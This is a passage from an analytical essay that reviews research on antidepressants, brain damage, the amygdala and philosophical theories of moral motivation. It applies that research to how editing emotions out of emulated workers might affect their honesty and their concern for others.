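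Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, replaced the dilemmas with choices about real money and real pain. They first adjusted an electric shock for each of 89 volunteers until it was mildly painful. Each volunteer then made 172 choices between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer. In half of the conditions the volunteer would receive the shocks, and in the other half an anonymous stranger would. At the end, the computer picked one choice and carried it out. The choices were confidential, so volunteers gained no credit for sparing the stranger.

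From these choices the researchers calculated how much money a person would give up to prevent one shock.

| Who would receive the shock | Placebo | Citalopram |
|---|---|---|
| The volunteer | 35p | 60p |
| The stranger | 44p | 73p |

People on a placebo paid more to spare a stranger from electric shocks than to spare themselves. A single 30 mg dose of citalopram raised both amounts by about two thirds. The drug did not change how strong a shock had to be to hurt. Its effect on payments was larger in lighter people, who received a higher dose for their weight.

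This is the only antidepressant experiment described here that measured moral motivation, since the volunteers gave up money to protect somebody else. It is good evidence that a single dose makes people pay more to avoid causing pain. But the drug increased what volunteers would pay to avoid their own pain just as much, so it does not seem to have increased their concern for others in particular. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* describes a likely mechanism, in which serotonin helps people hold back from an action when they expect something bad to follow. That would make volunteers less willing to shock a stranger, but not necessarily more willing to help a stranger whom somebody else was shocking.

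Crockett and colleagues also gave 86 other volunteers either a placebo or levodopa, which raises dopamine. People on levodopa no longer put a stranger's pain clearly above their own, and they chose to give the stranger about ten more shocks over the experiment. The effect was weaker than citalopram's and needs to be replicated. But it would matter to an employer, because a programmer trying to make a worker keener might well start with dopamine, which is closely tied to the pursuit of rewards.

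### Distress at other people's pain

Rütgen, Pletti and colleagues (2019), in *Antidepressant treatment, not depression, leads to reductions in behavioral and neural responses*, tested 29 people with depression before treatment and again after three months on antidepressants. All began on escitalopram, and nearly half later switched to another drug. Thirty-five untreated healthy people took the same tests three months apart.

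The participants watched short videos of people who seemed to be undergoing a painful sound treatment. They rated either how unpleasant it was for the person in the video or how unpleasant it was to watch. Before antidepressant treatment, the patients' ratings were much like the healthy group's. After three months, the patients' average rating of their own discomfort had fallen from 51.6 to 42.1, while the healthy group's had barely changed. The patients' activity in brain areas that respond to other people's pain had also fallen.

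The patients' ratings of how unpleasant the pain was for the person in the video did not change significantly, and neither did their scores on a questionnaire about empathic concern. Their brains also responded to painful shocks to their own hands much as before. So the patients seem to have lost some of their distress at other people's pain, but not their understanding of it or their general sense of being warm towards others.

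The study's design cannot establish the causal claim in its title. Rütgen and colleagues did not randomly assign patients to a drug or a placebo, and the patients whose depression improved most also had the largest falls in distress. Recovery could therefore have caused the change, for example by making patients less inclined to dwell on unpleasant things. *Downsides to the empathic brain?*, a review of empathy in depression, calls the interpretation preliminary for a similar reason.

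Rütgen and colleagues did not measure helping, and they say the effect on it could be positive or negative. A nurse who is less upset by a patient's screams might concentrate better on treating him, but she might also be slower to come when he calls because the sound bothers her less.

### Dose, duration and measure

Citalopram seems to make people more careful of others, while months of antidepressants seem to make some people care less. Dose probably isn't the main reason for the difference. Citalopram is a mixture of two mirror-image molecules, and escitalopram is the active one, so Crockett's 30 mg of citalopram contained about 15 mg of escitalopram. Rütgen's patients averaged 13.6 mg a day and Langley's volunteers took 20 mg. Dose may still matter over longer periods, since a daily drug builds up in the body and clinicians see more blunting at higher doses. But Rütgen and colleagues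 found no relation between patients' doses and how much their distress fell.

Duration of treatment is a more promising explanation. Langley and colleagues (2025) point out that a first dose of an SSRI can lower serotonin in some parts of the brain, and that some changes in the brain's connections appear only after two or three weeks. A volunteer two hours after a first capsule is therefore in a different state from a patient in the third month of treatment. Crockett's volunteers were not obviously blunted. If anything, they felt slightly more troubled than the placebo group, though that difference could have been chance, so we can learn about a sudden change in serotonin from their results but very little about blunting. Langley's volunteers, after nearly four weeks, did not show the shift in moral judgment that Crockett had found after one dose, which fits this explanation. However, the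 two studies used different moral tests, so the comparison is loose.

The studies also measured different things. Crockett's volunteers decided whether to cause harm, Rütgen's patients watched harm they could do nothing about, and Price's patients described how much they cared in their daily lives. The same person could be unwilling to hurt a stranger, yet less upset at seeing a stranger hurt and less interested in the stranger's troubles. An employer who tested only whether an edited worker would do harm could miss a loss of interest in doing good.

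Differences between the people tested make the comparison even harder. Healthy volunteers have no depression to recover from, whereas a patient who says she cares less after treatment may partly be comparing herself with a time when she worried about everyone constantly.

A better experiment would give healthy people an SSRI or a placebo for two or three months, record how blunted they felt, and then offer them chances to work for their own benefit or a stranger's, as Lockwood and colleagues did with vmPFC patients. If the drug made all rewards less motivating, the volunteers should work less for both themselves and the stranger. If it weakened only their concern for others, they should work less only for the stranger. None of the antidepressant studies described here can distinguish between these two effects.

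## Whether moral belief can motivate without feeling

Many of the patients and offenders described so far can say what is right but seem less moved than other people to do it. Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about how belief and motivation are connected. David Hume held that reason alone moves nobody to act, so a belief about duty has no effect without some desire or feeling. Immanuel Kant held that recognising a duty can be enough to move someone to act. An emulated worker that kept its moral beliefs after an emotion edit might also keep its moral motivation if Kant is right, but if Hume is right, its conduct depends on what the edit does to its desires.

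### Hume, Kant and desire

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) sets out an argument for Hume's side based on how beliefs and desires relate to the facts. If the auditor who discovered the hidden shortfall had believed that the pension fund was full, she should have given up that belief when she saw the accounts. But if she wanted the fund to be full, the accounts gave her no reason to stop wanting it. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world and desires aim to change it, so Humeans conclude that no belief can do what a desire does. Some opponents answer that one state of mind could do both if the belief and the desire concerned different things. The auditor might believe that somebody ought to repay the pensioners and, in the same state, want the repayment to happen. Others think that a moral belief can produce a new desire.

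Desires differ from feelings, since someone can want to save for retirement, and do it every month, without feeling anything. Timothy Schroeder, Adina Roskies and Shaun Nichols reviewed the neuroscience of motivation in 2010. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they concluded that the brain's emotional system is closely linked to the system behind voluntary action but distinct from it, unless emotions are themselves partly made of desires. So even if Hume is right that action needs a desire, someone who lost a feeling could still act well if the desire survived.

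Kant's view also leaves some room for feeling. He thought people feel respect for the moral law, and that this feeling comes from reason itself. PhilPapers' *Kant moral motivation* notes that scholars disagree about whether respect helps motivate people or merely accompanies the motive. If it helps, then even on Kant's view an edit that removed respect could do harm.

### Internalism and externalism

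Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right must be motivated to do it, at least to some degree, though a stronger motive may outweigh this one. Externalists think the motivation depends on something further, usually a desire, which a person might lack. *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation* (Kauppinen 2013) explains that internalists suspect moral judgment would have no point if it made no difference to what people do.

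Michael Smith defended internalism by considering what happens when people change their moral views. Suppose a woman who protests outside an abortion clinic becomes convinced that abortion is permissible. We would expect her to stop. Smith thinks externalists can explain this only by attributing to her a general desire to do whatever is right. He finds this an odd picture of good people, who care directly about justice and other people's welfare. Externalists reply that a person can have both kinds of desire. A mother may want to do right and also simply want her child to be well.

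Internalists have more difficulty with cases in which motivation fades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who works for twenty years to help the sick and poor, then decides she has done enough. She still believes she ought to help, but the belief no longer moves her, and she is neither depressed nor confused. Some internalists therefore require only that a moral belief be connected to a moral judgment that comes with motivation, such as one the person made in the past. This allows for her case, but an edited worker's present beliefs would also count as moral even if it never acted on them again, because many of its past judgments had moved it.

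### Roskies's argument from brain damage

Roskies thought that brain injuries could help settle the dispute. Adina Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, calls people with vmPFC damage "walking counterexamples" to internalism. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If internalism is true, anyone who believes that an act is right is at least somewhat motivated to do it.
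2. People with vmPFC damage sincerely believe that some acts are right.
3. They are not motivated to do those acts.
4. Internalism is therefore false.

Michael Cholbi attacked the second premise. He agreed that the patients understand moral concepts and are not trying to deceive anyone, but doubted that they believe what they say. They might reason well from conditionals, such as "if enslaving people is wrong, then selling them is wrong", without believing that enslaving people is wrong. In *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, Roskies (2006) replied that conditionals alone cannot answer the question "Is it wrong to sell human beings?", so a patient who says yes, as healthy people do, must accept some unconditional moral claim.

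Cholbi also argued that the patients are poor at attributing beliefs to other people, so their reports of their own beliefs are unreliable. But they pass ordinary tests of understanding that somebody holds a false belief. They fail tests about social blunders, which also require working out how a remark would make somebody feel. Roskies compares the patients to people with hippocampal damage, who cannot form new memories of facts and events but keep the old ones. Nobody doubts that those people believe what they remember. She thinks people injured as adults likewise keep the moral beliefs they had already acquired, but that the injury disconnects those beliefs from motivation.

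Another way to deny the second premise is to argue that the judgments are not real moral judgments. A criminal who hopes for a lighter sentence may tell the judge that his act was "wrong" and mean only that other people call it wrong. The Brains Blog's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* applies this idea to psychopathic people, who "can state moral rules, but they do not appreciate them". This explanation fits vmPFC patients less well, because they often ignore social expectations and have little obvious reason to recite them. It also needs evidence besides the failure to act. Otherwise the internalist assumes that a real moral judgment must motivate, which is the point in dispute.

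Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine offered several replies to Roskies, including that the patients are motivated after all. That reply is a serious problem for her third premise. She relied on the patients' conduct and on their missing skin responses to emotional material, but a person can want something without having a skin response. The patients whom Lockwood and colleagues tested in 2024 still worked for a stranger, though less often than other people did. That looks like weak motivation, which internalism allows. The study doesn't settle the matter, since nobody asked those patients whether they thought they ought to help. They might have regarded the work as optional, or been moved by something other than a moral belief.

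Failures in daily life are ambiguous too. *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (May, 2019) gives the example of a patient who believes that guests ought to thank their host but does not fully grasp that she is now a guest, so she lacks the particular judgment that should move her. EVR may have had the same trouble when he put his savings into the partnership.

Smith's version of internalism avoids the counterexample by applying only to people who are practically rational. EVR was bad at pursuing even his own interests, so perhaps he does not qualify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roskies anticipated this reply and argued that if being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, Smith's claim is true by definition and we learn nothing special about morality from it. The claim is more informative if we can identify rationality separately,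 for example by whether a person keeps appointments and follows plans. We could then test it by looking for someone who did all this and sincerely believed in a duty but had no inclination to perform it.

Roskies acknowledged in 2007 that the evidence was inconclusive because the best tests had not been done. Her argument gives good reason to expect that an injury can leave moral beliefs in place while weakening their effect on motivation, but it does not show that the effect can disappear entirely. Even a weakened effect would give an employer reason to worry, since a worker who cared only faintly about fraud might still let it pass.

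### Emotion and reasoning in moral judgment

Roskies treats moral belief as separable from emotion, but sentimentalists think emotion is part of moral judgment itself. Jesse Prinz argues that moral judgments motivate because they consist of emotional attitudes, and emotional attitudes motivate. He cites brain scans that show emotional activity during moral judgment, and experiments in which a change of mood shifts people's verdicts. Anger, for example, makes people judge bad acts more harshly but does not make them judge good acts more favourably. He also cites an experiment about two marijuana smokers. One says smoking is wrong but feels no guilt, and the other says it is fine but feels guilty. Most respondents thought only the smoker who felt guilty really believed smoking was wrong.

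The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a good objection to this case. Emotions might regularly accompany moral judgments without being part of them, and the marijuana experiment shows only how most people use the word "believe".

Nichols, Roskies's co-author on the 2010 review, makes the narrower claim that strong feelings help people distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, a view he shares with Blair. May replies that the relevant studies did not change people's emotions to see whether their judgments changed, and that other researchers have had trouble reproducing some of the results. Experiments that do change emotions provide little support for sentimentalism. In a well-known experiment, people who breathed a foul smell judged incest more harshly, but when researchers combined many such studies, the effect was tiny and possibly zero.

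May thinks that moral judgment comes mostly from reasoning, much of it unconscious. People quickly infer how much harm an act caused, whether the agent intended it and whether the agent acted or merely let something happen. Feelings often follow from these conclusions. People have little sympathy for a student who missed classes to go away with friends, but plenty for one who missed them because of a car accident. A feeling can also help reasoning by directing attention. Someone who watches a film about refugees may feel compassion, notice suffering that he had overlooked and conclude that his country should admit them.

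May also believes that moral conclusions can create new desires. In one set of experiments, people could flip a coin to decide whether they or somebody else received a benefit. Among those who flipped, the result favoured the flipper about 90% of the time, though a fair coin would have done so about half the time. Yet these people rated their conduct as moral, while people who took the benefit without flipping did not. May infers that even cheats want to act in ways they can justify to themselves. This is some evidence that moral beliefs influence conduct, but the cheats had all their emotions and may have flipped the coin to avoid feeling guilty.

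May's rationalism is also only partly reassuring about emotion edits. He doubts that morality depends on full emotions such as guilt and compassion, but he accepts that slight feelings help guide unconscious inference. On his view, an edit that removed only the full emotions should do limited harm to moral judgment, but one that also removed the slight feelings could damage reasoning of every kind.

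### Kennett's argument from autism

Jeanette Kennett (2002), in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, uses autism as a test case for Kant's side. Many philosophers explain psychopathic people's indifference to morality by their lack of empathy. Kennett points out that people also describe autism as a lack of empathy, yet autistic people do not seem indifferent to morality. Many have trouble reading others but are conscientious, sometimes strikingly so. Kennett concludes that a concern to find out what one has reason to do, and to do it, can support morality without empathy.

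The argument depends on "empathy" meaning the same thing for autistic and psychopathic people, and it probably doesn't. Autistic people mainly have trouble working out what somebody feels, whereas psychopathic people have more trouble sharing the feeling. Many autistic people are upset once they know that somebody is suffering. An autistic man might miss the signs that his sister is unhappy, then cancel his holiday to help her when she tells him. His conduct shows that a person can be good without reading faces quickly, but it doesn't show that he could be good without caring about her.

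The contrast also has more than one explanation. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Autism and Sociopathy* suggest that the two groups might understand morality equally well but differ in motivation, perhaps because autistic people have internalised Kantian rules. Or autistic people might better understand the difference between moral and conventional rules. Brewer and colleagues found that some autistic adults may judge by learned rules, which fits Kennett's account, but this finding concerns only judgment, not motivation.

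Even a person who follows rules out of conscience may do so partly because breaking them feels terrible. Kennett's strongest evidence would be someone who felt neither concern for others nor discomfort at doing wrong but still made sacrifices because the reasons for them seemed good, and autistic people as a group do not fit that description.

### Predictions for an edited mind

Suppose an employer removes the auditor's compassion and guilt. She keeps her moral beliefs, habits and memories, and she can still get angry. She then finds another hidden shortfall in a pension fund, and reporting it would cost her a bonus.

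| Position | Prediction for the auditor | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Humean externalism | She calls the concealment wrong, but reports it only if a suitable desire survived the edit | She acts on her belief although no surviving desire favours it |
| Internalism about rational agents | If she is still practically rational and thinks she ought to report it, she is somewhat inclined to | She runs her own life well, believes she ought to report it and has no inclination to |
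| Sentimentalism | Her judgments weaken or become hollow where they depended on compassion or guilt, but not where they depend on anger | Her judgments stay just as firm and sincere on every subject |
| May's rationalism | She judges much as before, and her beliefs can still move her, unless the edit has disturbed her reasoning, her attention or the link to action | She notices and understands everything relevant, but her judgments change or her beliefs create no new motives |
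| Kennett's Kantian view | She reports it because she thinks she has good reason to, if her concern for reasons survived | Her conscientiousness disappears along with her compassion, though she still sees the reasons |

A single decision to report the shortfall would be hard to interpret, because auditors report shortfalls out of habit. A better test, based on Smith's case of the protester, would be to persuade the auditor of a duty she had never considered, such as warning another copy of herself about a dangerous assignment. The employer could have the same conversation with an unedited copy. If both copies accepted the duty but only the unedited one gave up something to perform it, the edit would have weakened the link between belief and motivation. If the edited copy did not accept the duty, the edit would probably have damaged her judgment, as sentimentalists expect, or the reasoning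 behind it.

The employer could also vary how much the auditor has to notice. In one version, the evidence of the pensioners' hardship would be scattered through hundreds of letters. In another, somebody would put the worst letter in front of her and ask what she ought to do. If she acted only in the second version, the edit would have damaged her attention to morally important facts. If she said in both versions that she ought to act but did nothing, her motivation would more likely be at fault, and the employer should check whether she also neglected her own plans. If she did, that would suggest a general failure to act on her judgments, which would not refute Smith's view.

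Humeans are the hardest to refute, since they can explain almost any action by supposing that some desire remained. To make their view testable, they would have to say in advance which desires the edit had removed and what the auditor would stop doing as a result.

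## Fear and what is lost without the amygdala

Removing fear has the closest human parallel of all the proposed emotion edits, because disease has left a few living people with almost no fear. Fear is a chain of events more than a single feeling. Suppose a cyclist hears a lorry close behind her. Her brain registers the sound as a threat, then her heart speeds up, she feels afraid and she steers towards the kerb. Afterwards the road makes her uneasy and she takes another route. Detection, bodily response, feeling, avoidance and learning can each fail, so "removing fear" could mean several different edits. An employer would presumably want to remove the feeling and keep the rest.

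*The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) places the amygdala near the start of the chain of events that leads to fear. When a cyclist hears a lorry, sensory areas of her cortex represent it, and the amygdala connects them to the brainstem and hypothalamus, which run the bodily response. On this account, a cyclist without an amygdala would still hear the lorry, but the sound would not set off that response, and she would have nothing to feel as fear.

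Amygdala damage also seems to affect the detection of threats. Bach, Hurlemann and Dolan (2015), in *Impaired threat prioritisation after selective bilateral amygdala lesions*, asked people to search for a particular face in a crowd. Healthy people found angry faces faster than happy ones. A.M. and B.G., identical twins with damage to both amygdalae, found happy faces faster.

### Patient S.M.

The best-known person without a working amygdala is an American woman whom researchers call S.M. She has Urbach-Wiethe disease, a very rare genetic condition that can leave calcium deposits in the brain. It destroyed both of her amygdalae, probably while she was growing up, but she scores normally on tests of intelligence, memory, language and perception. She was 44 when Feinstein and colleagues described their attempts to frighten her.

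The researchers first took S.M. to an exotic pet shop. She had told them for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them, but she went straight to the snakes. She held one for more than three minutes, rubbing its scales and touching its tongue, and never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. She asked 15 times to touch one of the larger snakes, although an employee kept telling her they could bite. Somebody also had to stop her from touching a tarantula. When the researchers asked why she wanted to touch something she knew was dangerous, she said she was overcome with "curiosity". She had once behaved in much the same way with a large snake outdoors, so the safety of the shop doesn't explain her behavior.

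At Halloween the researchers took S.M. to a haunted house in a former sanatorium, along with five women she had never met. She led the group down the dark corridors, laughed at the actors dressed as monsters, and frightened one of them by poking it in the head. She rated her fear at zero throughout, but said she was excited, as she would be on a rollercoaster. Ten clips from frightening films also produced little or no fear, while other clips made her laugh or shout in disgust. She said most people would find the frightening clips scary, so she understood what fear is and what causes it.

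S.M. then carried an electronic diary for three months. It prompted her three times a day to rate how strongly she felt each of 50 emotions, and she completed it 156 times. "Fearless" had the highest average rating. She consistently gave the lowest possible rating to "afraid", "scared", "fearful", "nervous", "guilty" and "ashamed".

Feinstein and colleagues conclude that her deficit is mainly limited to fear, but her diary responses for "guilty" and "ashamed" give some reason to doubt this. She may have had nothing to feel guilty about when the diary prompted her, and no healthy people kept the same diary for comparison. Still, an employer who removed a worker's amygdala could not assume that the worker had lost only fear.

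People have held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, and have explicitly threatened to kill her. An act of domestic violence nearly killed her. Police reports support her account. She remembers feeling upset and angry, but not afraid, and in many of the incidents she acted without any urgency. She lives in a poor area with a lot of crime, which must explain some of this history, but Feinstein and colleagues also think that she has great difficulty noticing approaching danger and learning to avoid it.

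S.M. has no criminal convictions. Two clinical psychologists who interviewed her without knowing about her condition thought she was resilient and even "heroic". Her clean record is hard to reconcile with the idea that fearlessness by itself makes people dangerous to others, though it is not a measure of moral motivation. Psychopathic people also react weakly to threats, and many of them harm others, but S.M. has mostly been the one harmed.

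### Panic without the amygdala

S.M. did eventually feel terror in a laboratory. Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues (2013), in *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*, asked her and two other patients to take one deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide. The gas is harmless at this dose, but for up to a minute it makes people feel that they are suffocating. John Wemmie, the senior researcher, had found that in mice the amygdala itself detects carbon dioxide and produces fear, so he expected the patients to stay calm.

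All three patients panicked, according to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013). They gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to tear off their masks. S.M. cried for help. The patients called the experience panic and said it was completely new to them. Only three of 12 healthy people panicked.

The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, asked whether the patients felt fear as other people do, since they had so little experience of it. But S.M. talks about fear appropriately, and all three patients acted like people in terror. It seems safe to draw the more cautious conclusion that people can feel something very like fear without an amygdala.

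In the minutes before the breath, many of the healthy people began to sweat and their hearts sped up, but the patients showed no fear. The researchers concluded that fear can arise in at least two ways. Threats in the outside world, including a mask and a warning about what is coming, produce fear through the amygdala. Threats from inside the body, such as a sense of suffocation, can produce it through other areas, possibly the brainstem or the insula.

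In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016) later tested the internal route with a different trigger. They injected the twins A.M. and B.G. with isoproterenol, a drug similar to adrenaline that makes the heart pound. Both became anxious. B.G. felt very short of breath and had a full panic attack, whereas A.M. felt no breathlessness and did not panic. Their responses suggest that this kind of panic depends on what a person feels in the chest, though two people are too few to establish a rule.

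The carbon dioxide study also raised the possibility that a healthy amygdala restrains panic. If amygdala damage made no difference, the chance that all three patients would be among the six people who panicked would be about 4%. With only three patients, this result is no more than suggestive. The patients may also have panicked more readily because the feeling was so unfamiliar.

An employer who deleted the amygdala from an emulated worker would therefore not eliminate its fear. The worker would stop fearing external threats, but a fault in its lung simulation could still convince it that it was suffocating, and it might be less protected against panic than an unedited worker.

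### Losses and rare dangers

When people weigh financial risks, they tend to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, which economists call loss aversion. Someone who gives losses twice as much weight as gains will refuse a coin flip that could lose them $100 unless it could also win them more than $200.

De Martino and colleagues (2010) tested S.M. and A.P., two patients with damage to both amygdalae. *Deciding for Future Selves Reduces Loss Aversion* describes the result as a "dramatic absence of loss aversion". The patients responded normally to the size of a reward, so they had not stopped caring about money.

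Some employers might see this as an improvement. A worker without loss aversion would accept an even bet to win $110 or lose $100, which gains $5 on average. A firm that can make thousands of small, independent bets like this should take them all, but a typical loss-averse person would turn them down.

Judging decisions only by their average outcome is dangerous when a loss can be permanent. Suppose each decision has a 99% chance of increasing a firm's capital by 3% and a 1% chance of destroying it. Each decision raises the firm's expected capital by about 2%, so a worker who looked only at averages would keep accepting. But the firm would have only about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of surviving a hundred such decisions. A short trial would probably not reveal the problem, since the firm would have a 90% chance of surviving the first ten.

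Nobody needs fear to do this calculation if somebody has stated the 1%. In most real decisions, nobody states the probability of the danger or even points the danger out, so a person has to notice it or learn about it from bad experiences. The Iowa Gambling Task tests this kind of learning, and Bechara and colleagues found in 1999 that patients with amygdala damage also do badly at it. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* lists them among the people who lack the normal skin response when anticipating something unpleasant. Unlike patients with vmPFC damage, they also lack a response to the penalty itself, so they may never learn to treat the bad decks as bad.

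Other evidence makes the amygdala's part in loss aversion less certain. In *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010) found that two patients with Urbach-Wiethe disease chose differently when the same outcome was worded as a loss instead of a gain, as healthy people do, though the patients gambled more overall. In *Disentangling Hippocampal and Amygdala Contribution to Human Anxiety-Like Behavior*, three patients with damage deep in the temporal lobes were less deterred than healthy people by larger possible losses, but the analysis attributed this to damage in the hippocampus, not the amygdala. Brain scans have also found signs of loss aversion in the vmPFC and the striatum, an area involved in reward, without any in the amygdala.

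Losing the amygdala therefore probably makes people take more risks, but the claim that it abolishes loss aversion rests on two patients. There is more evidence that people without an amygdala fail to notice and learn about danger. This would worry an employer more, because a worker who miscalculates a risk is easier to correct than one who doesn't notice it.

### Trust in strangers

*A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* reports that people without a working amygdala also rate strangers as more approachable and trustworthy than healthy people do, perhaps because they do not use signs of threat around the eyes. S.M. likewise feels little of the wariness that keeps most people at a distance. In the haunted house, she walked up to costumed strangers and touched them.

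People with amygdala damage can trust strangers in a way that looks like kindness. In the trust game, one player decides how much money to send to another. The experimenters multiply the amount, and the second player decides how much to send back. In *Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage*, van Honk, Eisenegger and colleagues (2013) gave the game to South African patients with Urbach-Wiethe disease whose amygdala damage was limited to the basolateral part. The patients sent strangers nearly twice as much as healthy people did. They did not take unusual risks when no other person was involved, so a general taste for gambling does not explain the larger amounts.

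But sending money in this game is an investment as well as a gift, and a sensible investor stops when the money does not come back. Rosenberger, Eisenegger and colleagues found in *The human basolateral amygdala is indispensable for social experiential learning* that patients from the same group failed to adjust their trust to a partner who betrayed it. S.M.'s repeated return to dangerous situations looks like the same failure to learn from bad outcomes, though her damage is more extensive. An emulated purchasing manager with this problem might pay in advance to a supplier who had already cheated the firm twice.

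### Generosity to close and distant people

A more recent experiment tested giving without the investment. Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025), in *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, tested five South African women with the same partial damage and 16 women without it. Each woman listed eight people at social distances ranging from 1 (the person closest to her) through 50 (someone she barely knew) to 100 (a complete stranger). She then divided sums of money between herself and each of them.

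Most people give less as social distance increases, a pattern that psychologists call social discounting. They often describe it with a simple equation:

amount given = V / (1 + k × N)

N is the social distance, V is roughly what the person would give to someone at no distance, and k measures how quickly generosity falls. Suppose two women both have a V of $80. The one with a k of 0.02 would give $78 to her closest friend and $40 to someone at a distance of 50. The one with a k of 0.06 would give her closest friend nearly as much, $75, but only $20 to the person at 50.

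The women with amygdala damage were less generous overall, and their generosity fell more steeply with social distance. Four of the five still gave to the people closest to them, while the fifth was ungenerous to everyone. Kalenscher and colleagues could not explain the difference by empathy, personality or the size of the women's social networks.

In Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity*, Tobias Kalenscher tried to reconcile this with the trust game. He thinks the basolateral amygdala helps people weigh their own interests against other people's in a particular social setting. Without it, they fall back on simple habits, some of which they may have formed in childhood and never revised. They assume others are trustworthy, so they send money in the trust game. When they are only dividing money, they keep it unless the other person is very close to them.

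Kalenscher applies the same idea to sacrificial dilemmas. In *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022) found that patients from this group refused to sacrifice one person even to save thousands. Kalenscher thinks they follow a fixed rule against harming anyone. Patients with vmPFC damage err in the other direction. If a firm used such dilemmas to check an edited worker's morals, it might mistake a refusal for scruples when the worker had merely stopped considering consequences.

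Kalenscher's explanation could fit almost any result, since he can propose a different habit for each test. It would be more convincing if he predicted the habit in advance. The experiment is small but troubling, because most of the people an emulated worker could harm would be strangers to it. The emulated auditor who discovered a shortfall in a pension fund has probably never met the pensioners. If an edit steepened her social discounting, she might stay loyal to her colleagues but do less for the pensioners, and her colleagues would be the ones vouching for her character.

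Partial amygdala damage is not the same as an absence of fear, however, and nobody has shown that these patients are less generous to strangers because they feel less afraid.

### Kidney donors and other people's fear

Some people at the opposite end of the scale give a kidney to a stranger. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, a study of children who become vegetarian by their own choice, cites estimates of more than 1,000 such donors in the United Kingdom and about 4,000 in the United States between 2001 and 2022. These donors accept surgery and the loss of an organ for someone they will probably never meet, so their conduct is direct evidence of moral motivation.

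The psychologist Abigail Marsh and colleagues scanned the brains of such donors. According to *Psychopathy to Altruism*, the donors had a larger right amygdala than other people, even after the researchers allowed for overall brain size. They also responded more strongly to fearful faces and less strongly to angry ones. Psychopathic people tend to have a smaller right amygdala and respond less strongly to fearful faces, although the evidence about their amygdalae is inconsistent. *Social discounting of pain* reports that donors also show less social discounting than other people, whereas Kalenscher's patients show more.

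The donors' moral views fit their conduct. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) compared 61 donors with 58 similar people. The donors were more concerned about harm, but not about other parts of morality, such as loyalty or authority. They more strongly supported helping everyone impartially, but were no more willing to harm one person to benefit others.

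Donors may understand a stranger's fear partly by reproducing it. In *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress in costly*, donors and other people waited for a painful stimulus, felt it, and watched a stranger go through the same thing. In the anterior insula, an area involved in sensing the state of the body, activity patterns were similar when people waited for pain and when they watched the stranger wait. The similarity was greater in donors. If people use their own fear to understand someone else's, editing out a worker's fear could also make the worker less responsive to frightened people.

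None of this shows that sensitivity to fear causes altruism. Marsh's team scanned people who had already chosen to donate, and caring about others may have led them to pay more attention to people's faces. *The neurodevelopmental precursors of altruistic behavior in infancy* provides a little evidence about which comes first. It links helping in early childhood to how infants respond to fearful faces, well before anyone could have taught them much about morality. That fits Blair's theory of how children learn morality, but a third factor, such as a more sociable temperament, could still produce both the response to fear and the helping.

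S.M.'s case is mixed evidence. She could not recognise fear in photographs of faces or draw a frightened face, though she could draw happy, sad, angry and disgusted ones. But according to the review of research on prejudice, people whose amygdalae are damaged later in life recognise fearful faces normally. An emulated worker edited as an adult might therefore still know when a customer was frightened, whether or not it was moved to help.

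Sensitivity to other people's fear probably helps people become altruistic, mainly by giving children a reason to care about the effects of what they do. The case that adults need it to remain altruistic is weaker, and there is no good evidence that people must fear for themselves to care about others. Fear for oneself often works against moral motivation. A prospective donor may withdraw because she dreads the operation, and an auditor may keep quiet about a fraud because she is afraid of losing her job. If only that fear could be removed, the auditor might become more likely to report the fraud. But the amygdala seems to be involved in both fear for oneself and sensitivity to other people's fear, so an edit aimed at one could easily weaken the other.

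### Rules in place of fear

An emulated worker would be safe from lorries and snakes, but it would still face thieves trying to copy its mind, business partners trying to cheat it, and contracts that could ruin it. It could also endanger other people. For example, an emulated engineer who felt no alarm at an odd reading from a chemical plant would put the people living nearby at risk.

Explicit rules may not make up for missing fear. S.M. had a rule to avoid snakes and spiders. She could state it and had apparently believed for years that she followed it, but it had no visible effect on her behavior at the pet shop. *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test* found a similar gap between knowledge and behavior when it compared the twins with 17 healthy women in a computer game with a virtual predator. The twins knew as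 much about the threat as the healthy women did, yet they spent less time in the safe area and went closer to the predator.

Fear does more than supply a rule about what to avoid. It interrupts what a person is doing, makes her want to get away, and extends to new dangers after a single bad experience. A written rule does this only if she remembers to consult it and cares enough to obey. S.M. had a rule, but it did not restrain her curiosity.

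Rules that the worker does not have to apply would be more reliable. The firm's software could block any payment above a set limit until an unedited colleague approved it, or shut down the chemical plant when the pressure rose too high. Organisations already use such controls, partly because frightened people make mistakes too. They work well for dangers that somebody has foreseen and can measure. They would not help with a new kind of fraud that kept every payment just under the limit. An uneasy feeling about a supplier is most useful in cases like that.

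Edited workers might also score very well on the firm's own tests. In *Paradoxical Facilitation of Working Memory after Basolateral Amygdala Damage*, Morgan, Terburg and colleagues (2012) found that people with partial amygdala damage had better working memory than healthy people. A manager who compared edited and unedited workers on a week of ordinary tasks could reasonably conclude that removing fear had made the edited workers sharper.

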